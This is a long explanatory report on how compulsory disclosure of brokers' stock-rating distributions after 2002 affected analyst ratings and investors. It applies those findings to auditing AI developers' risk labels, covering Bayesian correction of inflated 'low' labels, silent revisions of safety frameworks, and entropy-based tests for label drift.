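Eight of the ten banks replaced their rating scales in 2002, four of them on 8 September, the day before the distribution tables became compulsory. Many of the largest brokers' old scales had four or five tiers, but every new one that Madureira found from after 2001 had three, like the compulsory table.

On the day before its switch, each of the eight banks had negative ratings on fewer than 2% of its stocks. Right after it, seven of them had negative ratings on around 20% or more. They did this almost entirely by relabelling stocks they already covered. At those seven banks, more than 90% of the stocks in the new bottom tier had been rated neutral or better under the old scale, and at least 66% had been holds. More than 40% of the new neutrals had been buys or strong buys.

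Investors do not seem to have taken these changes as news. The stocks in the new bottom tier did not lose a statistically significant amount at any of the eight banks when the scale changed. In other periods, a downgrade typically came with a loss of more than 3%, relative to the stock's industry, over the three days around the announcement. Madureira suggested that investors may have dismissed the downgrades as a response to regulatory pressure, or may have already understood that the stocks' old ratings meant "sell".

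Price reactions to "hold" ratings support the second explanation. Madureira examined cases in which an analyst started covering a stock with a "hold" or raised it to "hold" from a lower rating. In most years before the rules, the stock's price fell. After the rules, it rose when one of the ten banks issued the rating. For other brokers the reaction was still slightly negative, though too small to distinguish from chance. Madureira also cites a survey from before the rules in which 79% of professional investors said they read "hold" as "sell". The word therefore seems to have regained its ordinary meaning at the ten banks. Professionals who already knew how to interpret "hold" gained little from this, but newcomers who took it literally were less likely to be misled.

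Most brokers' old scales had rated a stock against the whole market or no stated benchmark, but seven of the eight new scales rated it against its own industry. Negative ratings are easier to give on such a scale, because some companies in every industry must do worse than the rest, and an analyst can say that a stock will trail its rivals without predicting that it will fall. Part of the new balance may therefore reflect a different standard rather than greater candour. One bank told clients that its new ratings were "not directly comparable" with its old ones. Madureira noted that a new benchmark also let the banks revise their ratings without admitting that the old ones had been wrong.

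### How much the disclosure did by itself

Share prices had been falling since 2000, which would have made analysts more pessimistic even without a new rule. LeCompte, in *Aggregate Analyst Sentiment in the Long Run*, concluded from the Barber data that analysts follow the market and are most optimistic when prices are high. The bear market can explain much of the slow decline in buy ratings up to the summer of 2002, but it doesn't explain the later pace well. The share of buy ratings fell by 14 percentage points in the two years to mid-2002, by 15 in the next six months and by only 3 in the six after that. Share prices recovered during 2003, yet the ten banks kept their new, balanced distribution through December, when Madureira's data end.

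Madureira also tested whether the stocks' poor performance could explain the change. He compared new ratings of the same stock before and after September 2002, controlling for the stock's returns relative to its industry over the previous six months and leaving out ratings that banks issued when they switched scales. The odds of a new rating being negative were 4.42 times as high in the later period. If 5% of new ratings had been negative before, this would raise the share to about 19%. The test rules out the simplest market explanation, that analysts were merely marking down companies that had fallen behind their rivals, but a general loss of confidence in shares could still explain the change.

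The Global Settlement came too late to explain the timing by itself, since regulators announced it at the end of 2002 and most of the relabelling took place in September. But the ten banks already knew they were under investigation. New York's attorney general had announced his action against one broker in April, and the banks had good reason to look more balanced before the remaining cases were settled. Comparing them with other brokers gives a rough idea of how much this pressure added. If the ten banks rated about 20% of stocks negatively and the others about 10%, up from 3% or less in both groups, then the share of negative ratings rose by roughly 7 points across the industry and by another 10 at the ten banks. Some of those 10 points may be due to the banks' size and prominence rather than the settlement.

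The industry-wide part still combines the effects of the bear market, the distribution tables, the plain-meaning rule and the separation of analysts from bankers. The tables and the limits on reviewing drafts took effect on the same day. The rules covered practically every American broker, so no comparable group faced the same market without having to disclose. None of these studies can therefore measure the effect of disclosure alone.

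The timing of the relabelling suggests that the compulsory tables played a part. Four banks re-rated everything they covered on the eve of the first tables. A ban on bankers approving reports would not obviously lead to that, though it might change ratings one at a time as analysts revisited their companies. The banks had good reason to move disguised sells out of "hold" because of the plain-meaning rule, and to do it all at once because of the tables. A research professional told the Wall Street Journal in July 2002 that analysts would be less reluctant to give negative ratings once their firms had to display the distribution. Barber and colleagues also concluded that the decline in buys was due "at least in part" to Rule 2711. That is a fair reading of the evidence for a change in the labels, but the evidence that disclosure changed analysts' opinions is much weaker.

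### Whether the ratings became more informative

A broker's rating distribution helped predict how useful its advice would be. Barber and colleagues grouped brokers by their share of buy ratings and measured how stocks performed after each group changed its advice. Stocks that the brokers with the fewest buys upgraded to "buy" outperformed those that the brokers with the most buys upgraded, by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month, or about 6 percentage points a year. Downgrades to "hold" or "sell", however, were more useful when they came from the brokers with the most buys, by 0.46 percentage points a month.

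Both gaps are what one would expect if rare ratings carry more information. A "buy" is more selective from a broker that gives it to 30% of its stocks than from one that gives it to 80%, and it is more unusual for the second broker to stop recommending a stock. Investors could have used a published distribution to weigh ratings accordingly. According to LeCompte's summary, though, trading on the gaps might not have been profitable after costs, and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of them. Both gaps also narrowed after 2002. Investors may have started to use the tables, or the new scales may have changed what a high share of buys meant. The data include less than a year of compulsory tables, which is too little to tell.

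Madureira found in 2004 that the ten banks' ratings predicted returns about as well as before, but a larger study he later co-wrote found that ratings had become less informative overall. That study, *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009), compared November 2000 to August 2002 with September 2002 to December 2004. Optimistic ratings had become rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones had become more common and less informative. The later result deserves more weight because it rests on an additional year of data under the new rules.

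When a broker moves to a scale with fewer grades, its ratings can become more balanced but less informative, and the compulsory table shows only the improvement in balance. According to Institutional Investor, Morgan Stanley went from no sells to 33% buys, 45% holds and 22% sells when it overhauled its ratings. In the table's three categories, the chance that two of its stocks picked at random have different ratings rose from 46% to 64%. But if the old buys, which made up 64% of all its ratings, had been evenly divided between two grades of "buy", readers of the original scale would have seen different ratings 67% of the time, slightly more often than under the new scale.

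Analysts later restored some of the detail by marking a few favorite stocks as "top picks". Birru, Gokkaya and colleagues found in *Are Analyst “Top Picks” Informative?* that analysts used this designation extensively after the settlement. A portfolio of top picks earned 17.6% a year more than its risk would predict, and the picks were more valuable to investors than ordinary buys. Conflicts of interest could also influence which stocks were chosen as top picks. A three-category table doesn't show how many top picks there are, because it counts them among the buys. According to Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research*, the study found that the industry's research had improved for institutional investors, but that small investors had not benefited.

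### Whether banking ties lost their influence

The rules weakened the link between ratings and underwriting. Madureira found that, before the rules, the ten banks' odds of issuing an optimistic rating were about 50% higher for companies they had recently helped to sell shares, other things being equal. This difference largely disappeared after the rules took effect. Kadan and colleagues confirmed that affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, but found that they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. An earlier version of that study, Wang and Kadan's *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, concluded that the regulations had only "partially achieved" their goal. It also found that analysts in general were reluctant to be negative about companies that had recently sold shares, whether or not their own firm had handled the sale.

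In a 2009 paper in The Accounting Review, Chih-Ying Chen and Peter Chen compared analysts' ratings from 1994 to 2005 with two signs of a conflict of interest: how much money the rated company was raising from outside investors, and how much underwriting business the analyst's employer did. According to GAO's summary, analysts tended to give more favorable ratings when either was higher, both before and after Rule 2711, but the relationship was weaker after the rule.

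Two of the studies in GAO's review also checked whether analysts' ratings agreed with their own forecasts. An analyst's earnings forecasts imply a value for a share. If that value is $60, the analyst should be inclined to say "buy" when the share costs $50 and "sell" when it costs $70. One study found that before 2000, average ratings tended to be more favorable for stocks that looked expensive on the analysts' own forecasts. This tendency weakened after the SEC barred companies from giving information privately to selected analysts, and reversed after the rules and the settlement. The other study found that ratings and forecasts agreed significantly better after Rule 2711. Better agreement is stronger evidence of greater honesty than a rise in the number of sell ratings, because a firm can't produce it just by renaming its tiers.

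The separation rules and the settlement are the most likely causes of these improvements, since they acted directly on analysts' pay and bankers' influence. Disclosing the share of clients in each category may have helped by making favoritism easier to spot.

### What wore off

The share of buys began to rise again soon after the tables appeared. *Brokers' Stock Ratings Distributions and the Returns from their Stock Recommendations* (Chih-Ying Chen and Kun-Chih Chen, 2013) used the tables in the research reports of 50 large brokers and found an upward trend in buys between 2003 and 2011. The brokers published their distributions throughout this period, so disclosure alone did not keep the ratings balanced.

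Chen and Chen inferred that a high share of buys came mostly from brokers choosing better companies to cover, so they did not conclude that the old slant had returned. When a broker with a high share of buys started covering a stock with a "buy", the advice tended to be more profitable, and such brokers also forecast earnings more accurately. Brokers with a high percentage of banking clients among their buys tended to issue less profitable upgrades and less accurate forecasts. Chen and Chen inferred that this percentage mainly reflected bias, and it fell over the same period.

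A broker can change its distribution without altering any ratings by changing which companies it covers. If it has 60 buys, 30 holds and 10 sells and stops covering the 10 sells, its share of buys rises from 60% to 67%. Readers would be wrong to see this as growing optimism, or to apply the lesson of the 1990s and trust the broker less. In the Barber data, upgrades from brokers with few buys had been the better ones. The two results don't strictly conflict, because one concerns upgrades and the other new coverage, but they suggest that the meaning of a published distribution can change. Chen and Chen found signs that investors did not fully understand either percentage.

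After the rule changes, analysts also became more likely to issue sell ratings and downgrades at weekends, when investors pay less attention. The pattern was stronger among prestigious analysts, whose views are more likely to move prices. Share prices reacted only partly at first and kept drifting in the same direction afterwards, which suggests that some investors missed the news. A distribution table can't reveal this tactic, because it doesn't show which day each rating was issued.

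The eight banks that switched scales in 2002 stopped rating an average of 12% of the stocks they covered. Madureira found that the choice depended on a company's size and past performance rather than on its prospects, so the banks do not seem to have been hiding bad news. Research on smaller companies continued to shrink in later years. In December 2025 an SEC commissioner, in a statement carried by Markets Media, said it was no coincidence that Wall Street had produced much less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. The timing is suggestive, but the decline could also reflect other changes in the research business over those two decades, and the settlement's separation requirements presumably cost banks more than publishing a quarterly table of percentages.

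### The rules since 2015

In 2007 NASD and the NYSE merged their regulatory arms into the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA replaced Rule 2711 with Rule 2241 in 2015. The SEC's approval order in the Federal Register (2015) describes the new rule as the old one "with several modifications". Brokers still have to publish their rating distributions. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-30* (2015) set effective dates in September and December of that year for the changes.

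The Global Settlement has ended. In 2010 a court removed or modified some of its terms, mostly where comparable rules existed. In 2025 the remaining firms asked to be released from the rest, and the SEC consented on 5 December (SEC, *Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). The court then approved the change, according to *Time to Move On*, in which FINRA's chief executive, Cook, defends the decision.

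Arthur Levitt, the former SEC chairman who had complained about lopsided ratings in 1999, objected in the Wall Street Journal, particularly to losing the requirement that a chaperone attend every communication between analysts and bankers. Cook replied that Rule 2241 covers more than 250 other firms as well as those in the settlement. Levitt had cited an analyst at a firm outside the settlement who improperly helped to seek business in 2014 from a company planning to sell shares. Cook pointed out that analysts at several settlement banks had done the same for the same deal. FINRA punished both groups under its own rules. The case shows that the chaperones were not sufficient, but it does not show that they were useless.

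FINRA was reviewing its research rules when Cook wrote, and brokers have asked for lighter ones. *Form Meets Function* (SIFMA, 2025), the comments their trade association sent that June, proposes replacing certain disclosures about conflicts of interest with a standard statement that a firm *may* have business relationships with the company it is rating, or may own its securities. Firms would add details where they judged a conflict to be material. The proposal resembles what the NYSE allowed before 2002, when a report could say that the firm or its employees "may own options" in a company. Such a statement would be accurate in almost any report, so it would not help a reader tell a conflicted recommendation from an independent one.

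## Whether readers correct for inflated labels, and how to do it

Inflated stock ratings do less harm to an investor who knows that "hold" often means "sell". Trading records can show whether investors discount ratings, because those who do are less likely to buy after a "buy" rating. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2004), in *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?*, matched ratings from February 1994 to July 2001 with trades on the New York Stock Exchange. Large investors discounted the ratings, but small investors mostly took them literally.

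### How investors traded on the same ratings

The exchange's records do not identify traders, so Malmendier and Shanthikumar used the size of each trade to infer who made it. They attributed trades below $20,000 to individuals and trades above $50,000 to institutions such as pension funds, and left out trades in between, which could be either. They based these cutoffs on three months of older records that did identify the traders. The method still misclassifies some trades, since a rich individual can place a large order and a pension fund can split one up. Institutions' share of a company tended to rise in quarters when large trades leaned towards buying, but the correlation was only about 0.1.

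Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so the researchers worked out which side was more eager to trade. They counted a trade as started by the buyer if it was near the price sellers were asking, and by the seller if it was near the price buyers were offering. They then compared the balance of buyer-started and seller-started trades with the same group's usual balance for that stock in that year. The table below gives the difference in standard deviations over the day of the rating and the day after. Zero means ordinary trading, and a positive number means unusual eagerness to buy.

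| Rating | Large investors, unaffiliated analyst | Small investors, unaffiliated analyst | Large investors, affiliated analyst | Small investors, affiliated analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | +0.11 | +0.24 | −0.02 | +0.22 |
| Buy | +0.01 | +0.13 | −0.06 | +0.15 |
| Hold | −0.09 | +0.01 | −0.09 | +0.01 |

When the analyst's bank had no recent underwriting tie to the company, large investors bought on "strong buy", traded as usual on "buy" and sold on "hold". In effect, they treated each of these ratings as one step lower. Small investors took the ratings literally, buying on both "strong buy" and "buy" and trading as usual on "hold". Both groups sold on "sell" to a similar extent.

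Large investors discounted ratings from affiliated analysts more than those from unaffiliated analysts, and did not buy even when an affiliated analyst rated a stock "strong buy". Small investors reacted about the same way to favorable ratings from both groups.

Large investors also paid attention to an analyst's previous rating. They bought when an analyst raised a stock to "buy" but sold when one cut it from "strong buy" to "buy". Small investors bought in both cases, though less eagerly after a cut. The published version, *Are small investors naive about incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007), reports the same overall pattern.

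Mikhail, Walther and Willis (2007), in *When Security Analysts Talk, Who Listens?*, found something similar for changes in ratings. Small investors traded more on upgrades and buy ratings than on downgrades and hold or sell ratings. On average they were net buyers whichever way the rating moved, whereas large investors tended to sell after downgrades and sell ratings. The two studies differ on whether small investors sold on bad ratings, but in both, small investors took good ratings too seriously.

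### What small investors lost

Malmendier and Shanthikumar calculated the returns for an investor who bought every stock rated "buy" or "strong buy" and bet against every stock rated "sell" or "strong sell". Over the following year, an investor who followed unaffiliated analysts would have earned 4.5% less than the stocks' usual relation to the market would predict, and one who followed affiliated analysts would have earned 17.8% less.

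The second figure overstates the cost of trusting an affiliated analyst. Affiliated analysts by definition cover companies that have recently sold shares, and those companies often do badly afterwards whoever rates them. Among recent issuers alone, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5% over the year, compared with 13.8% for following unaffiliated ones. An investor who ignored the ratings and bought shares in every issuer when it sold them would have earned 15.8%.

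These losses are compatible with the earlier finding that the best-rated stocks did better than the worst-rated. An investor who bought only on "strong buy" and bet against everything else would have reduced the shortfall from 4.5% to 2.5% when following unaffiliated analysts, and from 17.8% to 3.9% when following affiliated ones. This crude correction would have avoided much of the loss, but it would not have made the advice profitable.

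The investors' actual trades were consistent with this calculation. Large trades earned 4 to 5 percentage points a year more per dollar traded than small ones. Mikhail and colleagues also found that large investors made money trading around rating changes and small investors lost money. *Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) examined 50 cases from the Global Settlement in which analysts had published opinions they did not hold. Institutions cut their holdings of the companies while the misleading research was coming out. *Did Small Investors Benefit from the Global Settlement?* (Dong, 2011) describes the result as a transfer of wealth between small and large investors.

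Investors who corrected for the slant held most of the money. Malmendier and Shanthikumar estimate that large investors' net buying and selling was about 20 times that of small investors. The evidence is mixed on whether share prices reflected the correction. Walker and Claassen (2006), in *What drives sell-side recommendation announcement returns?*, studied price reactions to about 5,400 rating changes in 1999 and 2002 and found no sign that an underwriting relationship made a difference. But in Dong's summary of a 1998 study, Lin and McNichols found that prices fell more after a "hold" from a company's lead underwriter than after one from an unaffiliated analyst.

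To the extent that prices reflect the correction, they protect small investors, who trade at a price that better-informed people helped set. Someone who takes a developer's "low risk" label too literally has no comparable protection. Experts may already discount the label, but no public number reflects their scepticism.

### Whether small investors could have known better

Small investors may have treated affiliated and unaffiliated analysts alike because it takes effort to find out whether an analyst's bank has underwritten a company. This is a weaker explanation for why they read "hold" literally, because anyone who followed ratings regularly could have noticed that fewer than 5% of them were negative.

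Small investors could also have favored brokers that did no underwriting, which made up 105 of the 382 brokers in the study. Stocks that these brokers rated "buy" or "strong buy" fell short of the market-based prediction by only 0.2% over the next year, compared with 3.7% for all unaffiliated analysts and 18.2% for affiliated ones. Yet small investors reacted less to these brokers' favorable ratings than to other brokers'. Malmendier and Shanthikumar take this as evidence that small investors are naive. However, the 105 brokers issued only about 5% of the ratings, so many small investors may never have come across them. The researchers concluded that the brokers' small size did not explain the result, but they had size data for only a small part of the sample.

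Small investors didn't seem to learn much from experience between 1994 and 2001, when their behavior showed no clear trend. It changed after August 2001, when the settlement of an investor's lawsuit over biased advice led to a lot of press coverage. Small investors then reacted less to ratings in general. From May 2002 they began to sell on "hold" ratings and to buy on "buy" ratings from independent brokers. The falling market may also have made them more cautious, but their new interest in independent brokers suggests they had learned something about conflicts of interest.

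Dong followed small investors' trades through 2006. Before the investigations of analysts began, small investors lost money by trading on rating changes. After the Global Settlement, they made a profit on average, while large investors' profit shrank. Small investors also reacted more strongly to rating changes after the settlement, so they had probably not become more sceptical. A simpler explanation is that the ratings had become more accurate, so investors who took them literally could now profit. If so, repairing the label helped these readers more than teaching them to distrust it. But the benefit to small investors is still disputed, because the study of "top picks" that Institutional Investor reported found none.

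### Whether tables and warnings help

*Investors' Reliance on Analysts' Stock Recommendations and Mitigating Mechanisms for Potential Overreliance* (Kelly, Low and colleagues, 2012) tested whether warnings and published rating distributions make people rely less on analysts' ratings.

In the first two experiments, participants received the same information about a company, except for the analyst's rating. Those who saw a "buy" thought the company was a better investment, and those who saw a "sell" thought it was a worse one. A "buy" had less influence when the researchers warned participants about bias and made them form their own recommendation. The same treatment did not reduce the influence of a "sell", which is reasonable, because analysts had little reason to give one insincerely.

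The third experiment tested the effect of showing people the distribution of ratings. Seeing that the analyst's firm gave mostly buys did not make participants rely less on its "buy". The distribution helped only when it came with an explicit warning that a very lopsided one could be a sign of bias. This is a serious problem for using disclosed distributions to protect ordinary readers, because the figures apparently meant little to people until someone explained them. Chen and Chen likewise found signs that investors misunderstood the published percentages.

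The warnings worked partly by making participants think less of the analysts' expertise and access to information. That may be an overcorrection, because a biased analyst can still be well informed, and a reader who concludes that the analyst is incompetent may discard useful advice along with the exaggeration.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

One alternative is to disclose the conflict of interest and let readers adjust for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this in the laboratory. Participants guessed how much money was in a jar of coins, with help from an adviser who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was high. Some participants whose advisers earned more for high guesses were told about that incentive.

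The disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more, and people did not discount the advice enough. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate once the other person had been warned, and that they also raised their figures to offset the discount they expected. They investigated both motives further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

Disclosure can leave people worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a jar holds $20 and an adviser with an undisclosed incentive suggests $24. The guesser takes off $2 out of general caution and says $22. After disclosure, the adviser suggests $28. The guesser, now more sceptical, takes off $4 but still says $24, which is $4 too high instead of $2.

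Other experiments have found more favorable results for disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that some of them suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms can reduce the harm. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own earlier findings, but the point matters for AI because staff who rate their employer's model "low" may well believe it, and a reader who looks only for deliberate deception will see no reason to discount the label.

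Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar exercise with advisers who had reputations to protect. They still conclude that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is less likely to help with AI risk labels, because customers rarely find out whether a label of "low" was correct, whereas a client can find out what was in a jar and so learn which adviser to trust next time.

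The harmful effect of disclosure may not carry over either. Readers already know that a developer has an interest in how its own model is rated, so a formal statement of the conflict would tell them little and may not make the developer feel much freer to bias the rating. A more plausible danger is that a long list of caveats makes a developer feel free to choose a milder word at the top of the page.

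### What to test with AI labels

Investors' behavior suggests that specialists will discount a developer's "low" risk label and that other people will not, but it can't prove this because AI risk labels have different readers and stakes. Some journalists have made the opposite mistake by reading "high" capability as "high" risk.

Kelly and colleagues' method would work well here. Researchers could give people the same summary of a model's tests and safeguards, labelled "very low", "low", "moderate" or not at all, and ask whether they would let the model handle their company's accounts. Any difference between the groups would measure the label's effect. A second experiment could add the developer's past ratings, with an explanation for half of the participants. Analysing security specialists and ordinary customers separately would help, since an average over the two could hide a difference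 like the one Malmendier and Shanthikumar found between large and small investors.

### Correcting a "low" step by step

Large investors could move every rating down a step because several steps of the scale were in use. Readers of AI risk labels can't do this if nearly every model is rated "low". They can instead ask how often the developer gives that label to models that don't deserve it.

Suppose 20% of models are risky, meaning that a thorough outside review would find more residual risk than the developer's definition of "low" allows. The developer labels 95% of the safe models and 70% of the risky ones "low". Out of 1,000 models, 760 of the 800 safe ones and 140 of the 200 risky ones get the label. A model labelled "low" therefore has a 140 in 900 chance of being risky, or 15.6%.

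A stricter developer might give the "low" label to only 10% of the risky models. In that case, 20 of the 780 models labelled "low" would be risky, or 2.6%. A reader who treats the first developer's "low" as though it came from the second underestimates the chance that a model is risky by a factor of six. Ignoring the label and assuming the original 20% would be more accurate.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

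1. Define "risky" so that someone could in principle check it. "Dangerous" is too vague, whereas "a competent outside team could get past the safeguards within a week" is specific enough.
2. Estimate the share of comparable models that are risky, without using the label. Here it is 20%, so the odds are 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25.
3. Estimate how often the developer gives the label to risky models and how often to safe ones, and divide the first figure by the second. Here that is 0.70 ÷ 0.95 = 0.74.
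4. Multiply the two results, which gives new odds of 0.184. To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds: 0.184 ÷ 1.184 = 15.6%.
5. Repeat the calculation with other plausible estimates and see whether they would change your decision.

The ratio in the third step measures how informative the label is. At 1, the developer gives "low" to risky and safe models equally often, so the label provides no information. At 0.74, it provides a little. The stricter developer's ratio is 0.11, so its "low" label is strong evidence of safety.

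The last step matters because the starting share and the developer's error rate are usually uncertain. The table below gives the chance that a model labelled "low" is risky, assuming throughout that the developer gives that label to 95% of safe models.

| Share of all models that are risky | 10% of risky models labelled "low" | 40% | 70% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 3.7% | 5% |
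| 20% | 2.6% | 9.5% | 15.6% | 20% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 21.9% | 32.9% | 40% |

Suppose a company can pay $1 million for extra monitoring that would prevent a $10 million loss if the model is risky. The monitoring is worth buying when the model has more than a 10% chance of being risky. If the company thinks that 5% of models are risky, it shouldn't buy the monitoring, whatever the developer's error rate. If it thinks that 40% are risky, it should buy the monitoring unless the developer is quite strict. The middle row is the only one where the decision depends mainly on how much the company trusts the developer, so investigating the developer's record would be most useful there.

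Inflation also affects the harsher labels, but less. The first developer withholds "low" from 60 risky models and 40 safe ones, so a model without the label has a 60% chance of being risky. For the stricter developer, the chance is 82%. In both cases, the harsher label is a good reason to be careful.

A second opinion justifies a separate calculation only if it rests on separate evidence. If an independent reviewer as strict as the second developer also rates the model "low", the chance of risk falls from 15.6% to 1.9%. If the reviewer only reads the developer's report and finds the reasoning sound, the reviewer may miss most of the developer's errors, and the chance could remain close to 15.6%. Reviews of AI risk reports have often been of the second kind, though a reviewer can still catch mistakes in the argument.

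### Why the share of "low" labels is not enough

The inflating developer in the example labels 90% of its models "low". A reader who saw this in a published distribution of labels might suspect inflation, but a strict developer with safer models could publish the same figure.

Suppose the strict developer has 1,000 models, of which only 59 are risky. It gives "low" to about 894 of the 941 safe models and to 6 of the risky ones, or 900 in total. Both developers then publish the same distribution of labels, but a model labelled "low" has a 0.7% chance of being risky if it comes from the strict developer and a 15.6% chance if it comes from the inflating one. The share of models labelled "low" depends on how many models are risky, how often risky models get the label and how often safe ones do, so readers can't work out all three from that share alone.

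The distribution is much more useful if the reader has an independent estimate of how many models are risky. If 200 of the 1,000 are risky, at most 800 "low" labels can be correct. A developer that gives out 900 must have mislabelled at least 100 models, so a model labelled "low" has at least an 11% chance of being risky. The chance is at most 22%, which is the case if all 200 risky models are among the 900. The reader can work out this range without knowing how honest the developer is.

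AI developers also rate far fewer models than brokers rate stocks. The strict developer in the first example labelled 78% of its models "low". If it rated only ten models, it would label at least nine of them "low" about a third of the time by chance. A handful of releases is therefore weak evidence that a developer is inflating its labels.

### Learning the error rate when disasters are rare

The hardest number to estimate is the share of risky models that a developer labels "low". Stock ratings are easier to check, because someone who follows 100 "buy" ratings can compare them with 100 share prices a year later. Small investors seem to have learned little from such results for years, but researchers could use them to measure the bias in the ratings.

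Catastrophes provide almost no such feedback. A "low" label might mean a 0.1% chance of catastrophe per model per year when the true chance is 1%. After 50 models have each run for a year, the chance of having seen no catastrophe is 95% if the label is right and 61% if the true chance is 1%. A clean record is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the label is right. It would take about 330 model-years without a catastrophe to raise that ratio to 20. Even that figure assumes that models fail independently, but models trained in similar ways may share a flaw. Developers also replace their models so often that much of the record would cover systems no longer in use.

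Smaller failures are more common than catastrophes, so readers can learn from them sooner. Security incidents led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings from "very low" to "low", and gave outsiders some evidence of how accurate the earlier rating was. But a developer that judges everyday failures well may still be wrong about catastrophes, which can depend on abilities that nobody has yet seen a model use.

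Outsiders can correct for inflated labels most directly by rechecking a random sample of the models labelled "low". If they examine 20 and find that 3 are risky, they can estimate that 15% of the models with that label are risky, without knowing how many models are risky overall or how often the developer errs. With so small a sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 38%. If they find no risky models among the 20, the figure could still be as high as 14%, or higher if the reviewers miss some risks.

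## How to test a series of labels for drift

To find out whether the meaning of a developer's labels has changed, an auditor has to compare labels from different dates, because rechecking a sample of models shows only how accurate the labels are now. In the test below, the auditor first collects the record, then checks for compression, a moved standard, euphemism and a changed consequence. The auditor needs all four checks because a developer can move its standard without changing the mix of its labels, or soften its wording without doing either.

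### Step 1: List every label

The auditor makes a table with one row for each label the developer has issued. Each row gives the date, the exact wording, the definition in force on that date, the evidence the developer cited and the action the label required. For the hypothetical developer that rates models by their usefulness to hackers, one row might show that it labelled a model "High" on 3 March 2025, when High meant completing at least ten of twenty hacking tasks. The model had completed twelve, and the label required an outside team to try to break the safeguards before release. The auditor also adds a row for any model released without a label, since a developer may stop issuing labels that have become inconvenient.

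The definition can be the hardest column to fill, because developers revise their safety frameworks without listing everything they changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of frameworks from twelve developers, 43 dated versions in all, commitment by commitment. Where a developer had published a changelog or announcement, Zhu checked whether it disclosed each important change. Of 392 such changes, the developers' accounts left out 30% entirely. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment, or the general kind of commitment, without explaining how it had changed.

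Developers failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one, counting vague mentions as failures. An auditor who relies on changelogs will tend to miss the changes that matter most. The only safe method is to compare the full texts and keep a dated copy of each, because on nine occasions developers replaced a file without giving the new text a new version label or address.

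Language models did much of the coding for this study, and no other person coded the changes independently. The coding was least reliable in separating full mentions from vague ones, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%. Zhu also left out system cards, where most risk labels appear, so the collection can help an auditor find old definitions, but the auditor still has to gather the labels.

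### Step 2: Measure compression

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about a label before seeing it. If a developer gives every model the same label, there is nothing to be uncertain about and the entropy is zero. It is highest when the developer uses all its tiers equally often. The formula is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of labels in a tier and Σ means adding up the results for all the tiers. A tier that the developer never uses adds nothing. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

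Suppose the developer's early labels are 10% Low, 40% Moderate, 40% High and 10% Extreme. The two outer tiers contribute 0.33 bits of entropy each and the two inner ones 0.53 each, for a total of 1.72 bits out of a maximum of 2 for four tiers. If the later shares are 0%, 5%, 95% and 0%, the entropy is only 0.29 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of equally used tiers, which falls from 3.3 to 1.2 even though the scale still has four tiers.

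Entropy is only a ceiling on how much the labels can tell a reader about the models. A developer that chose labels by rolling a four-sided die would reach about 2 bits, and its labels would be worthless. To measure what the labels actually convey, the auditor needs mutual information, which is the entropy of the labels minus the entropy that remains once one knows how dangerous each model is:

*I* = *H*(label) − *H*(label, given the danger)

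For the die, knowing the danger doesn't help to predict the label, so the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. Suppose instead that half of all models are dangerous and that the developer uses only two labels, Low and High. If the developer is always right, the labels convey one bit. If it is right 80% of the time for both kinds of model, they convey 0.28 bits, although the entropy of the labels is still one bit.

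Mutual information can distinguish the strict developer from the inflating one, even though both labelled 90% of their models "low". Both sets of labels have an entropy of 0.47 bits, but the strict developer's labels provide 0.17 bits of information about whether a model is risky, compared with 0.06 bits for the inflating developer's.

The drawback is that mutual information requires a measure of danger that doesn't come from the label, ideally from outside reviews. An auditor who has only the developer's own test scores can check how closely the labels follow those scores, but not whether the scores are any good. Mutual information also doesn't depend on what the words normally mean. A developer that always called dangerous models "low" and safe ones "high" would get a perfect result, because a reader who knew the code could reverse it.

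Both measures are unreliable for short series. As *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities* (2015) explains, entropy calculated directly from a small sample tends to be too low and mutual information too high. Rare tiers may be missing from the sample, and chance patterns can look like real connections. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) gives the approximate size of the errors. With *r* tiers, *s* levels of danger and *n* models, entropy is too low by (*r* − 1)/(2*n*) and mutual information too high by (*r* − 1)(*s* − 1)/(2*n*). Dividing these figures by 0.69 converts them to bits. With four tiers, four levels of danger and 20 models, labels that carry no information about danger would typically appear to convey about a third of a bit. The auditor can subtract this amount, though the correction is rough for so few models.

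It is better to do the calculation for one developer and one kind of risk at a time than to pool several developers to get a longer series. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers' frameworks define risk tiers and thresholds differently, so a change in the pooled figure might only mean that one developer had released more models than before.

### Step 3: Re-rate old and new cases

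To find a moved standard, the auditor has raters judge the new models under the old definition and the old models under the new one. Suppose the hypothetical developer required ten completed tasks for High in 2025 and sixteen in 2026, and released ten models in each year. The re-rating might give these results:

| | High under the 2025 definition | High under the 2026 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Ten models from 2025 | 3 | 1 |
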